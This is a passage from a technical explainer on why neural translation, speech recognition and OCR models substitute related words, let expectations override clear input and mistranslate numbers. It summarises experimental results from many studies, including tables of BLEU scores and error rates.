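The second change added a more direct path from the source word to the output. The usual $h$ mixes the source word with its neighbors and with the translation so far. For the direct path, the network takes the vectors of the source words themselves, before the encoder has mixed in any context, and averages them using the attention weights. A small extra network turns this average into a second vector, $h^{\ell}$, which produces its own set of scores:

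$$s_e = w_e \cdot h + b_e + w_e^{\ell} \cdot h^{\ell} + b_e^{\ell}$$

Nguyen and Chiang tested both changes on nine datasets. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. These are six of the results:

| Translation task | Original network | Fixed lengths | Fixed lengths and direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil to English | 11.1 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
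| Turkish to English | 12.6 | 16.4 | 19.1 |
| Hungarian to English | 23.0 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| English to Vietnamese | 25.3 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| English to Japanese, Wikipedia | 24.5 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| English to Japanese, travel phrases | 53.7 | 52.9 | 51.3 |

Both versions were significantly better than the original network on every dataset except the travel phrases, where the test set was small and the differences were not significant. The largest improvements were on small datasets. In a later test with word pieces instead of whole words, fixing the lengths also raised BLEU from 19.7 to 22.2 on a much larger English–German dataset, but adding the direct path lowered it to 20.4.

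In the examples that Nguyen and Chiang print, the original network turned a relief conference in Kenya into one in Myanmar, and 34 deaths in India into 700. Fixing the lengths corrected both. It did not correct "Anthony Fauci", which came out as two unknown-word markers. That is arguably better than the wrong name, but the network produced the right one only with the direct path. The scores of that final network show why:

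| | Fauci | Unknown-word marker | Anthony | Ahmedova | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with $h$ | 0.522 | 0.566 | 0.263 | 0.555 | 0.546 |
| Cosine on the direct path | 0.762 | −0.009 | 0.644 | 0.173 | 0.150 |
| Combined bias | −8.71 | −1.25 | −8.70 | −8.66 | −8.73 |
| Score | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

All the vectors used with $h$ now have the same length, but "Chan" and "Ahmedova" still fit the context slightly better than "Fauci". The direct path puts "Fauci" ahead because "Fauci" matches the source word far better than the other two names do. This is close to what the explanation predicts, but the network learned both paths together. It may have come to rely on the direct path to tell names apart, and the cosines with $h$ might have been better if it had been trained without that path.

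The BLEU results are weaker evidence for the explanation than these tables, because BLEU rises with any improvement in wording. Nguyen and Chiang did not count how many related-word errors each change removed.

### Vector length, rarity and similarity

The mistake with "Fauci" involves a rare word, a short vector and a set of similar names. Other experiments change one of these at a time.

Vector length seems to matter less than the "Fauci" example suggests. In preliminary tests on Turkish, Nguyen and Chiang's baseline scored 13.8 BLEU. Fixing only the word vectors' lengths appears to have raised this to 14.2, and fixing the length of $h$ as well raised it to 16.1. Most of the gain thus came from fixing $h$'s length, which is the same for every candidate and controls how strongly the softmax favors the top scores. In *Transformers without Tears*, Nguyen and Salazar (2019) fixed the word vectors'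 lengths in transformers and gained about 0.3 BLEU on average across five small datasets. On a large English–German dataset, a model with fixed lengths and another change to the network scored 27.57, against 27.58 without either.

Word frequency can also affect scores independently of similarity. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces part of this effect in BERT and the early language model GPT-2 to one set of bias values just before the output. Removing these values lowers the probability of common words and raises that of rare ones. Shrinking them by a suitable amount made the generated text more varied but still fluent, which suggests that these models store word frequency largely separately from other information about words. This preference applies to common words in general, so it doesn't explain why the wrong word is related to the right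 one, but it can affect which one the model produces when both fit. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports this pattern for facts. When a common fact and a rarer one share much of their wording, language models tend to give the common one in place of the rarer one.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation* (Tokarchuk and Niculae, 2023) isolates the effect of similarity by comparing translation models with and without it. The models predict a vector and then output the word whose vector is nearest. Some used word vectors from an ordinary translation network, where related words are close together. Others used random vectors, so "Norway" was no closer to "Tunisia" than to any other word.

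| Translation task | Sentence pairs | BLEU, learned vectors | BLEU, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish | 207,000 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Romanian to English | 612,000 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| English to German | 9.1 million | 31.3 | 31.8 |

(The learned vectors' score for German is from greedy decoding, which suited them better there than beam search.)

The learned vectors did better when there was little data, as expected if similarity helps a model generalize, but the random vectors did slightly better when there was a lot. On rare words, the random vectors did better in all three language pairs and also beat the ordinary softmax network.

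Tokarchuk and Niculae found that most rare words had almost the same learned vector as their nearest neighbor, which was usually another rare word. Some of these neighbors may have been related in meaning, but others were probably close only because the network had seen too little of either word to separate them. The experiment therefore shows that crowded vectors cause errors, but not that similar meaning alone does. Mixing nine parts learned vector with one part random vector gave the best or joint-best BLEU score on all three tasks. The random part apparently added enough distance between words while keeping the benefits of similarity.

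*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell apart easily confused names such as San Diego and San Francisco. Across about 7,800 people, places and other named things, models were generally more accurate on those whose internal vectors were well separated from others. This correlation doesn't show that separation improves accuracy, because better-known names may have both better-separated vectors and more training examples.

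### Related words inside transformers

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a transformer that can describe images, and asked it to name pictures from a standard clinical test. The damaged model made many of the same types of error as people with aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke. These included semantic errors, such as "moth" for "butterfly". For 79.5% of 278 patients, some noise setting reproduced the patient's rates of all seven types of response.

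In a second study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the model's errors with those of 88 patients, picture by picture. Pictures that led to semantic errors in the model tended to do so in the patients too. Errors based on sound, such as "mat" for "cat", did not match in this way, which makes sense because the model has no stage that assembles sounds. The study also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the vocabulary, on a scale where values near 0 mean that a few words dominate. The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors and 0.59 for unrelated words. The model thus tended to name a related object when only a few words were still likely. Because the noise was artificial, these results show which words lie close together in the model, but not how often an undamaged model confuses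 them.

A transformer's attention heads are small units that each move information from some positions in the text to others. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each head adds to the score of each possible next word after prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mostly on Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

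*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines how models complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". It describes "relation heads", attention heads that respond to "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. "Subject heads" respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Some heads do both. "Italy" gets the highest score because both kinds of head raise it, though neither kind would reliably produce it alone. *InversionView* (2024) describes findings that fit the same pattern for the prompt "LGA 775 is created by", where the subject and the relation both raise the score of "Intel".

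The contributions add up much as they do in the centimeters example. One raises the scores of the whole category, and another has to pick out the right item. If the second is too weak, the model outputs a different country. Chughtai and colleagues add that the relation heads may be less independent of the subject in larger models.

Models also seem to learn the category before the item. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and other details. The models quickly learned how common each answer was overall. They then stopped improving for a long time, performing about as well as a model that knows which cities people come from but not who comes from where. They learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, and did so most slowly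 for the people mentioned least often. A model that has seen too little about a person can therefore give a real city as the birthplace but choose the wrong one.

The most direct evidence on errors comes from *On the Tip of the Tongue* by Ruscio and Thompson (2026). They asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, factual questions such as where someone was born. When a model's top-scoring first token was wrong, they compared its score with the correct token's score. They split the difference into a part linked to word frequency that stayed the same across questions and a part specific to the question.

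The constant part favored the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, depending on the model. That looks like strong support for a frequency effect, but Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final vector to see which changes would correct the error:

| Change to the final vector | Failures where the right token then came first |
|---|---|
| Remove the direction linked to frequency | 1.7–5.4% |
| Set the wrong token's support to a typical level | 2.6–7.6% |
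| Raise the right token's support to the level typical of correct answers | 83–92% |

In the "3 cm" example, this would mean that the main problem is the 0.5 from the input, not the 0.9 from frequency. The edit that worked requires knowing the right answer, so it can help diagnose these errors but not prevent them. When Ruscio and Thompson separately tested five Qwen3 models, the edit corrected 47% of failures in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 85% in the one with 14 billion. The edit also affects only the first token, and when the eight main models went on to finish their answers, only 31% to 38% were right.

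The explanation from 2016 therefore holds up fairly well in transformers, though it should put less weight on frequency and more on weak support for the right item. The main gap is that these studies of transformers' scores test how models recall facts from training. In text normalization and translation, the evidence for the right item is in the input, where attention can reach it directly. Support for "centimeters" may therefore fail less often, or for other reasons, than support for someone's birthplace.

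## When the model's expectation overrides the input

Closeness between word vectors helps explain which words a model confuses, but not why it writes the wrong unit for "cm", which can mean only centimeters. A second cause of substitution errors is the model's expectation, because the words it has already written can make one continuation so likely that the input has little effect.

### Weighing expectation against evidence

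Bayes' rule offers a way to separate the two influences. Suppose a speech recognizer has written "I flew to" and now has to choose between "Greece" ($a$) and "Graz" ($b$). With $c$ for the output so far and $x$ for the sound, the odds are

$$\frac{p(a \mid x, c)}{p(b \mid x, c)} = \frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(b \mid c)} \times \frac{p(x \mid a, c)}{p(x \mid b, c)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the expectation before the word is heard, and the second is the evidence from the sound. If "Greece" is 100 times more likely than "Graz" beforehand, and the sound is 20 times more likely if the word is "Graz", then "Greece" is still 5 times more likely overall.

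Separating expectation from sound is a way to analyze the result. The network itself combines everything it has received into one score per word. In those scores, the expectation favors "Greece" by 4.6 points (the natural logarithm of 100) and the sound favors the other word by 3.0, so "Greece" scores 1.6 points higher.

If both ratios are accurate, "Greece" is the better guess and will be right five times out of six. But the errors all affect people who say "Graz", because the model outputs "Greece" whenever they say it that indistinctly.

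A model can also make this error when the evidence is strong, if it gives the evidence too little weight. *Decomposition of surprisal*, a 2024 paper on human language processing, uses a form of Bayes' rule with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the evidence:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_0(w)\, p(x \mid w)^{\lambda}$$

Here $p_0(w)$ is the expectation, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary rule. Suppose clear speech favors "Graz" by 10,000 to 1, while the expectation favors "Greece" by 100 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, "Graz" wins by 100 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the same speech evidence counts as only about 40 to 1, so "Greece" wins by about 2.5 to 1. Reading "3 cm" as "three kilometers" looks like this second kind of error, because the characters are clear.

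Ordinary training may encourage a model to favor its expectation over the input. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (2016) describes a failure in which inputs are "explained away" by highly predictive output prefixes, where a prefix is the output so far. When the prefix is usually enough to predict the next word, the training loss is already low, and the model learns little about what the input adds. The paper proposes estimating how probable the input is given the output instead. Few people would write "3 cm" to mean "three kilometers", so a good model of this kind would give that reading a low score however natural it sounds. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee et al., 2019) reports that this approach improved German–English translation by up to 3.2 BLEU, though BLEU does not measure how many substitutions the approach prevented.

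### How much of a prediction comes from the input

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each prediction depends on the source sentence and how much on the prefix. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the word the model ranks first and sets its total "relevance" to 1. It then works backward through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one raised its value. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, for example, a unit with a relevance of 0.6 passes back 0.45 and 0.15. Nothing is lost on the way, so at every step $t$ the shares that reach the source words and the prefix words add up to one:

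$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Voita and colleagues applied this method to transformers that translate English into French, averaging the results over 1,000 sentence pairs. The first word depends entirely on the source, since there is no prefix yet. The source's share of the influence then falls as the translation gets longer. They expected this decline, because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and makes fluency more demanding. A low source share is therefore not a fault in itself.

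The source's share also depends on the prefix. Giving the model the beginning of an unrelated sentence sharply reduced the source's share at every later position, even if that beginning was only one token long. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. They also concentrated on fewer source words, which suggests that they were more confident about which words were relevant.

These shares don't directly show how likely a substitution is. Whatever the prefix adds equally to "centimeters" and "kilometers" cancels out, so even a small contribution from the source can determine which one the model outputs. A large source share doesn't prevent a substitution if it comes from the wrong source word.

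*Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests individual words in speech recognition more directly. The researchers replaced the sound of one word or short phrase with silence and measured how far the probability of the correct transcript fell at that point. They tested six recognizers with 1.5 to 24.3 billion parameters. Depending on the recognizer, 33% to 49% of the single words it had transcribed correctly were at most twice as probable with the original sound as with silence.

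When the recognizers then transcribed the edited recordings, they still produced 76% to 83% of the words and phrases in the fifth that depended least on their own sound, but only about 1% in the fifth that depended most. This reliance on context had no visible relation to accuracy. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average word error rate, 5.2%, but 44% of its correct single words depended only weakly on their sound. The recognizers would evidently have produced many correct words without the sound of those words, though neighboring sounds may have helped in some cases, so they weren't necessarily relying on the surrounding words alone.

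### Exposure bias and unfamiliar text

During ordinary training, a translation model always predicts the next word from a correct prefix, taken from a human translation. In use, it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model trained only on correct prefixes may learn to rely on them too much, and one wrong word can then lead to others.

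The effect is easiest to see on text unlike the training data. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained two German–English systems, a transformer and an older phrase-based system, on medical text and tested them on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Their average BLEU scores on the unfamiliar text were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.8. However, when Müller judged samples by hand, 35% of the transformer's translations were at least partly fluent but did not convey the source, compared with 4% for the phrase-based system. The transformer translated a German subtitle meaning "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about drug levels in patients with kidney problems.

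Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same medical training data to test whether exposure bias was partly responsible. They compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, in which the model produces its own candidate translations $\tilde{y}$ and learns to make the bad ones less probable:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde{y}} p(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

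The penalty $\Delta$ grows as a candidate's wording departs from the human translation $y$. The model learns from its own outputs, so it also learns from imperfect prefixes. The table shows the share of fluent but unrelated translations on unfamiliar text for each number of partial translations kept in beam search.

| Training | 1 kept | 4 kept | 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 33% | 39% |
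| Followed by minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

On medical text, the ordinary model produced such translations only 1% of the time.

Wang and Sennrich investigated why a wider search made matters worse by comparing the probabilities the ordinary model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only in the first few words. After that, the probabilities were about the same. If an unrelated sentence remains a candidate after the first steps of the search, the later steps do little to rule it out, and a wider search keeps more such candidates. Minimum risk training widened the probability gap in favor of the correct translation. Voita and colleagues found that this training also increased the source's relative contribution to the prediction.

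These results concern translations wholly detached from the source, not substitution errors. A translation that is right except for "Norway" in place of "Tunisia" would probably count as at least partly adequate, so these percentages would exclude it. Exposure bias also can't fully explain the first wrong word in an output, because the prefix before it is correct. It may contribute if training on correct prefixes has made the model neglect the source in general, but neither study counted single-word substitutions.

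*Speech Meets ELF* (2026) argues that the two failures are ends of one continuum. Its model, which generates text by gradually removing noise instead of writing one word at a time, makes translation errors that range from a single swapped word to an entirely unrelated sentence. Evidence from speech recognition suggests that the two failures can at least vary separately. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when their recognizer added words nobody had said, its attention was heavily skewed toward text over audio. When they strengthened its connections to the audio, insertions fell from 3.69% to 0.74%, but substitutions rose slightly, from 4.78% to 5.20%. Substitutions here include any differing word, related or not, but the result still shows that reducing invented words need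 not reduce wrong ones.

### Expected words in speech recognition

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested models on 700 synthesized spoken sentences in which one word was unusual for its context but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" in place of "white rice". OpenAI's Whisper wrote a more expected word in 153 of them (22%), and Qwen2-Audio in 251 (36%). Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder unchanged but passes its output to a much larger language model, so its stronger tendency to write the expected word probably comes from the language model.

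Expectations about meaning also affect the result in the encoder, before the decoder produces any text. Glazer and colleagues took the sentences each model had got wrong and disrupted one internal component at a time with values recorded from white noise. For 136 of Whisper's 153 errors, at least one disruption restored the spoken word, and disrupting parts of the encoder was enough for 130. This isn't a remedy, because the researchers looked for components that would fix known errors and didn't show how disrupting them would affect correct transcripts.

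The same conflict can arise with names. *CLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to retrieve likely names for a speech recognizer, explains that a short name may last only a few hundred milliseconds, and that a strong language model can override such weak evidence in favor of a common word. This account fits measurements of dictation systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), where every system tested wrote English names correctly less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, but much of the difference came from recordings with a fan running or a whispering speaker. In quiet recordings, no system had a clear gap, and for two systems the gap shrank from 6.5 points to under 2.

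The odds formula predicts this, since expectation matters most when the sound is weak. But the quiet recordings contained only 123 words from names, so a moderate gap could have gone unnoticed. The figures also include misspelled names, which aren't substitution errors if the misspelling isn't a real name.

### Expected words on a printed page

Vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, can read documents. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software relies much less on knowledge of the language. Researchers can compare the two by testing both on clearly printed text that contradicts expectation.

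Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* with 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. In one version of the English documents, they scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and counted the scrambled word as the correct transcription. The table shows how often eight of the 15 systems they tested got these words wrong, and how many of those errors were the original word.

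| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% |
| docTR (traditional) | 0.8% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% |

For olmOCR-2-7B, that comes to roughly three restored words in every 100 scrambled ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the strength of each system's expectations about language. Two results fit this explanation poorly. olmOCR-2-7B had the highest share even though it is specialized for documents. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, restored nothing, so a capable language model evidently doesn't have to rewrite what it reads.

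A model may rewrite a word despite attending to it. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model paid more attention to scrambled words than to normal ones in several layers, both early and late. Whether it restored a word to its normal spelling depended on how much scrambling had changed the model's internal representation at its last layer. It restored 20 of about 400 scrambled words, and 19 of these were in the quarter whose representations had changed least. All 20 had seven letters or fewer. The model restored none of the 138 longer words, in which scrambling leaves a less recognizable pattern.

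The amount of visual detail also matters. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens before reading it. They varied the number of tokens and how predictable the text was. One version of the text replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and another used random strings of letters. The figures are the percentage of the output that was correct.

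| Mode | Ordinary text | Absurd replacements | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (fewest visual tokens) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 19.8 |
| Small | 95.2 | 91.6 | 42.1 |
| Base | 97.9 | 97.3 | 61.7 |

Absurd words lowered the model's score by 11 points with the fewest tokens and by less than one point with the most. Some of its errors were substitutions, such as reading "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". The random strings exaggerate the effect of expectation, because unfamiliar letter sequences may also be harder for a model to represent and write. They were legible, though, since the traditional system PaddleOCR-v5 still scored 89.5% on them.

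In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered the characters, the error rates of five vision-language models rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, while those of two traditional systems rose by only 3 to 6 points in both languages. For Greek, they also compared each word's probability with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong but real word, the image had contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings of letters, whereas for Qwen3-VL-8B it had contributed more. So some of these substitutions come from relying too little on the image, but others occur while the model is using it.

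### When a strong expectation helps

A model's expectations can help correct unreliable input. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), a Qwen vision-language model received a handwritten page and Tesseract's faulty reading of it. Its corrections cut the character error rate by 8.6 points, to a still very high 60.6%. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model correct transcripts without seeing the page. This significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but made the output of six of seven worse in Arabic.

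General knowledge of a language helps least with rare names, because it makes them seem unlikely. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) found that a language model's knowledge of the world was not enough to correct them, so its method gave the model a list of similar-sounding names from the context and sentences containing them. In the "Graz" example, such a list might reduce the expectation in favor of "Greece" from 100:1 to 10:1. With the same indistinct sound, "Graz" would then win by 2:1.

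No fixed weight on the evidence suits both clear and unreliable input. Suppose the speaker says "Greece", but noise distorts the audio so that it seems to favor "Graz" by 1,000 to 1. The recognizer wrongly writes "Graz" with $\lambda = 1$ and correctly writes "Greece" with $\lambda = 0.4$, but that lower weight also turned a clearly spoken "Graz" into "Greece" earlier. A model could avoid this by estimating how reliable each recording is and setting the weight accordingly.

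Even when the letters are clear, the right output for misspelled text depends on what the output is for. Someone listening to a document probably wants "prbolem" read as "problem", whereas a historian or a court may need the misspelling. On their own, models are inconsistent about correcting misspellings. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, one Qwen model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

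Explicit instructions help only partly. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing, its word error rate fell from about 2.3% to 1.7% on pages with scrambled words, but rose from 0.29% to 0.66% on unaltered pages.

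## Why numbers come out wrong

The surrounding words help a model avoid many mistakes, because most wrong words fit the sentence badly, but they give almost no protection against wrong numbers. "The company has 4,182 employees" is as natural as "The company has 4,812 employees", so a model that translates the sentence or reads it aloud has to get every digit from the input.

### An exact rule for too many cases

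Nearly any string of digits is a number, so a spelling check can't show that 4,182 should have been 4,812. Context sometimes rules out values, such as 430 for a person's age, but it rarely leaves only one. In the odds formula for "Greece" and "Graz", the expectation for two nearby numbers would be close to 1:1. The choice then depends almost entirely on the evidence from the input, so a small flaw in how the model represents that evidence can change the result.

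A model also can't memorize the reading of every number. It can memorize the reading of "cm", but there are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, and it will have seen very few of them in training. It has to learn a rule instead. The rule for English is short, since 29 words are enough to name every whole number from 1 to 999,999, but the model has to apply it exactly. If a model copies each digit correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it gets a ten-digit number right with probability $0.999^{10} \approx 0.990$, so about one in 100 comes out wrong.

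The errors also follow no pattern that a tester could look for. Li and Sproat write that a neural model might read 1,234,567 correctly up to the last two digits and then, for no obvious reason, end with "seventy six".

### Learning Russian number names

Gorman and Sproat (2016), in *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*, tested how well a recurrent network could learn such a rule. They chose Russian for its complicated number names. The network received a string of digits with labels for grammatical case and gender, and had to produce the number's name in the right form. An existing text normalization system generated 22 million training examples covering numbers from one to a million, and the network trained on them for a day.

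On 240,000 new test items, the model's error rate was below one in 10,000. As far as Gorman and Sproat could tell, it made no mistakes with the endings, which are the hard part for people learning Russian. Its mistakes were in the values, so the correct number could not be recovered from the output. For example, it read 9801 as 9701, replacing "eight hundred" with "seven hundred" in the correct case. The errors also varied between training runs, so a list of known bad numbers would not have solved the problem.

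Gorman and Sproat then simplified the task by dropping the case endings, and trained two kinds of network on much smaller sets. They tested each on 1,000 random numbers.

| Training examples | Correct, without attention | Correct, with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 9,000 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

None of the test numbers appeared among the 9,000 training examples, so the network with attention had learned something general. But its perfect score doesn't prove that it had learned the exact rule. A network that misreads three numbers in every 1,000 would still get a perfect score on a test of this size about one time in 20.

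The 300 examples were the numbers up to 200 and 100 carefully chosen larger ones, roughly what a native speaker could write down on request. Neither network could learn from them. Gorman and Sproat's other method, which builds a finite-state grammar, got every value right from the same examples. In 2026, Li and Sproat found that Claude Opus 4.8 could learn invented number systems from a few dozen examples.

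### Chinese large units

In the Russian example, one number word was wrong. In translation, a model often gets the digits right but the size wrong by a power of ten. This happens especially between English and Chinese, because the two languages group digits differently. English has a new word for every three zeros (thousand, million, billion), while Chinese has one for every four, such as 万 (*wàn*) for $10^4$ and 亿 (*yì*) for $10^8$. Neither Chinese word has a one-word English equivalent, so a translator has to recalculate the number.

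Take 三千五百亿. The characters 三千 mean 3,000 and 五百 means 500, so the whole expression means 3,500 亿:

$$3{,}500 \times 10^8 = 3.5 \times 10^{11} = 350 \times 10^9$$

That is 350 billion. Dividing the number of 亿 by 10 gives billions, and dividing the number of 万 by 100 gives millions.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, gave several systems a sentence with four such amounts, all in dollars: a company's revenue, profit, assets and cash.

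| System | 1000亿 | 5000万 | 三千五百亿 | 134亿 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 billion | 50 million | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
| Google Translate | 100 billion | 50 million | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 100 billion | 50 million | **35 billion** | **1.34 billion** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | **10 billion** | 50 million | **35 billion** | **3.4 billion** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 billion | **500 million** | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
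| Llama-3.1-405B | 100 billion | 50 million | **3.5 trillion** | 13.4 billion |
| Qwen-72B | 100 billion | **500 million** | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |

Seven of the eight errors (in bold) are off by a factor of exactly ten. The exception is 3.4 billion, which has lost its first digit.

The two wrong values for the assets differ by a factor of 100, and each matches a simple conversion mistake. Treating 亿 as "billion" gives 3,500 billion, or 3.5 trillion. Dividing by 100, which is correct when converting 万 to millions, gives 35 billion. We can't tell from the outputs alone whether the models made these mistakes. A reader who sees only the English has little reason to doubt that a company with $100 billion in revenue has $35 billion in assets.

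Google Translate got all four amounts right but left out the words "net profit", so in its translation revenue exceeds $100 billion, "reaching $50 million". A test that checks only the numbers would miss this error.

Units of measurement cause a related problem, because a translator can keep the original unit but must change the number if they convert it. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives two examples from test questions machine-translated into Danish. In a legal question, a 200-acre tract became 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. In a math problem, "2 miles" became "3 km", which is nearly the same distance but leads to a different answer.

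### Random numbers in fixed sentences

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, tested numbers separately from the rest of the sentence. They took real sentences, many of them about COVID-19, and replaced the number in each with a blank, as in "There have been [NUM] confirmed cases of COVID19 to date". They filled the blanks with random numbers and had the systems translate the sentences. A program then checked whether each translation had the right number, in digits or words, and the researchers reviewed the failures by hand to remove false alarms.

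The tests covered four kinds of numbers: whole numbers of up to ten digits, decimals, numbers written partly or wholly in words, and numbers with separators, such as 123,456.12. Wang and colleagues tested two commercial translators, which they call A and B, and a set of strong research models. The tests used translation in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali. System B did not support Nepali, so the table gives averages over the other six directions.

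| Capability | Commercial A | Commercial B | Research models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Decimals | 98% | 93% | 91% |
| Numbers in words | 88% | 83% | 79% |
| Separators | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| Average | 96% | 90% | 89% |

In Wang and colleagues' averages, B is well ahead of A only because the averages include A's results on Nepali. When translating from English into Nepali, A got 18% of whole numbers right. Nepali has its own digits, and A sometimes mixed them with the digits used in English and added extra ones, turning 670 cases into 70,700. All three systems did very well on Tamil, which also has little training data, so scarce data can't fully explain A's errors in Nepali.

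Many of the errors show how easily a model loses its place in a number:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1000009 | 100009 (commercial B), 10009 (research) |
| 518889 | 51889 |
| two hundred and two kg | 220 kg |
| ninety thousand six hundred thirty-eight dollars | 96,388 dollars (A), 9,638 yuan (B) |
| 100.01 million | 110.01 million (A), 100.1 million (B) |
| 7.415 million | 74.15万, which is 741,500 |

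Repeated digits were a common cause of errors. A row of zeros gives the model several nearly identical places to attend to, like the two 8s in 818 that led Javaloy Bornás and García Mateos's network to write "eighteen households".

How models divide text into tokens may add to the difficulty. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual method often splits long numbers into pieces of different sizes, so the model has to learn how the pieces fit together. Models still split numbers differently. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 into "922", "436" and "38" with the punctuation between them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro splits it into single characters.

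Separators caused another kind of error. German uses a comma as the decimal mark and a period to separate thousands, the reverse of English. Both commercial systems translated a distance of 9,756.001 miles into German as 9.756.001, which a German reader would read as more than nine million.

These pass rates come from systems that are more than five years old. They also don't measure how often ordinary translations contained a wrong number, because Wang and colleagues chose formats likely to expose errors.

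### Numbers in business text

Tang and colleagues wanted more realistic examples, so they collected sentences from real business documents and sorted the numbers into ten types. For each number they listed every acceptable translation. For 1.43亿, for example, the list has 143000000, 143,000,000, "143 million" and "0.143 billion", and a system passed if it produced any of them. They tested nine openly available models, three of them built for translation. These are the average pass rates:

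| Type | Example | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large units | 2.82 billion | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| Formulas | 48 x 48 | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Ratios | 16:9 | 88.5% | 96.9% |
| Ranges | between 300 and 500 | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Fractions | half | 92.0% | 81.1% |
| Special forms | three-fold | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Negative numbers | minus two | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Ordinals | 62nd | 95.1% | 96.1% |
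| Number strings | 01074316-002 | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Decimals | 3.525 | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The types that a model can usually copy, such as decimals and serial numbers, are near the bottom, and the type that needs conversion unless the model writes out all the zeros is at the top. Some of the other figures are based on few examples, including 19 formulas and 36 ratios for translation into Chinese.

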